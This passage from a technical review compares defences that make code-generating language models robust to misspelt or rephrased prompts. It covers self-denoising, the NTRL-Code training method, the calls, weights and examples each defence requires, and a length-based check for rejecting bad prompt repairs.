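| Repair with worked examples | −7.0 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| NTRL-Code | +3.7 | +3.5 | +3.4 |

As in the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, self-denoising was most useful for character errors. Individual results varied widely around the averages, from a gain of 4.3 points to a loss of 6.6. Many of the changes are too small to interpret. On HumanEval, for example, a change of 1.2 points is only two problems.

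Using a larger model for repair was no safer. When Qwen3-Coder-480B rewrote the rephrased MBPP problems, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 46.6% to 0.2%. Repair with worked examples reduced the 32B model's accuracy on misspelt MBPP problems from 80.0% to 19.2%. These drops probably occurred because the rewriting lost something the tests require, such as a function's name, though the paper doesn't identify the cause.

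The researchers' own method, NTRL-Code, uses self-denoising only during training, not when the model answers users. The model repairs a noisy prompt and writes 64 programs from the repaired version. Software then groups the programs by structure, ignoring variable names, and takes one from the largest group as a target. The model writes 32 more programs from the original noisy prompt, and training rewards those that resemble the target, contain extractable code and avoid repetition. The method needs no clean prompts or correct answers.

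NTRL-Code improved accuracy in all 27 combinations of model, benchmark and noise. For the smallest model, removing the self-denoising step reduced average accuracy by 2.1 to 3.1 points, depending on the noise. Repair can therefore be useful in training even when it is unreliable as a direct defence. One reason may be that a bad repair affects only one training target, and the model still answers the user's original prompt.

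Some of these gains may come from the model getting better at programming in general, since the main results cover only noisy prompts. The model also trained on unlabelled prompts from the test benchmarks. Training on HumanEval raised accuracy on LeetCode by only 1.1 to 1.7 points.

### What each defence requires

A developer who uses a model through a commercial service usually can't edit its weights, which rules out several of these methods. The next table compares what each method requires. "Extra calls" means additional calls to a language model once the system is in use.

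| Defence | Extra calls | Access to weights | Examples needed | Must know about the noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-denoising | One per instruction, or up to five if iterative | No | Three worked pairs | No |
| Fine-tuned self-denoising | Up to five per instruction | Yes, for the repair model | 2,882 pairs | No |
| Instruction ensembling | Five per instruction and four per sample | No | Three worked pairs | No |
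| Perplexity smoothing | None to the task model, but many to two small models | No | None | No |
| Representation alignment | None | Yes | 2,882 pairs | Yes, to switch its modules on |
| CoIPO | None | Yes | Many clean and noisy pairs with correct answers | No |
| CREME | None | Yes | One pair per kind of error, with tests | Yes, the kind of error |
| NTRL-Code | None | Yes | Unlabelled noisy prompts | Noisy prompts for training |

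Fine-tuned self-denoising can run the repair and the task on separate models, so a developer could train a small open model to repair instructions and send the repaired instructions to a commercial one. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

Methods that make no extra calls can still take a lot of computation to prepare. To find a layer in CodeLlama, CREME tests a replacement at each of 32 layers, with about five damaged copies each time, so it generates and runs roughly 160 programs for one pair. NTRL-Code generates 96 programs for each training prompt, or 76,800 over 100 training steps of eight prompts each. The NTRL-Code paper suggests training a copy of the model in the background while the original continues to serve users.

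Self-denoising can be used without first identifying which instructions are noisy, but only if it leaves clean ones alone. Agrawal and colleagues found that it caused almost no loss in performance on clean, short classification instructions. Neither study of code reports its effect on clean prompts, which is a serious gap because it made some damaged prompts much worse.

NTRL-Code includes a simple safeguard that any repair method could use. It rejects a repair and keeps the original prompt if

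|original length − repaired length| ÷ original length > 0.5

This catches a repair that deletes most of the prompt or adds a long explanation. It would still accept one that dropped a 40-character requirement from a 100-character prompt, or changed "ascending" to "descending".
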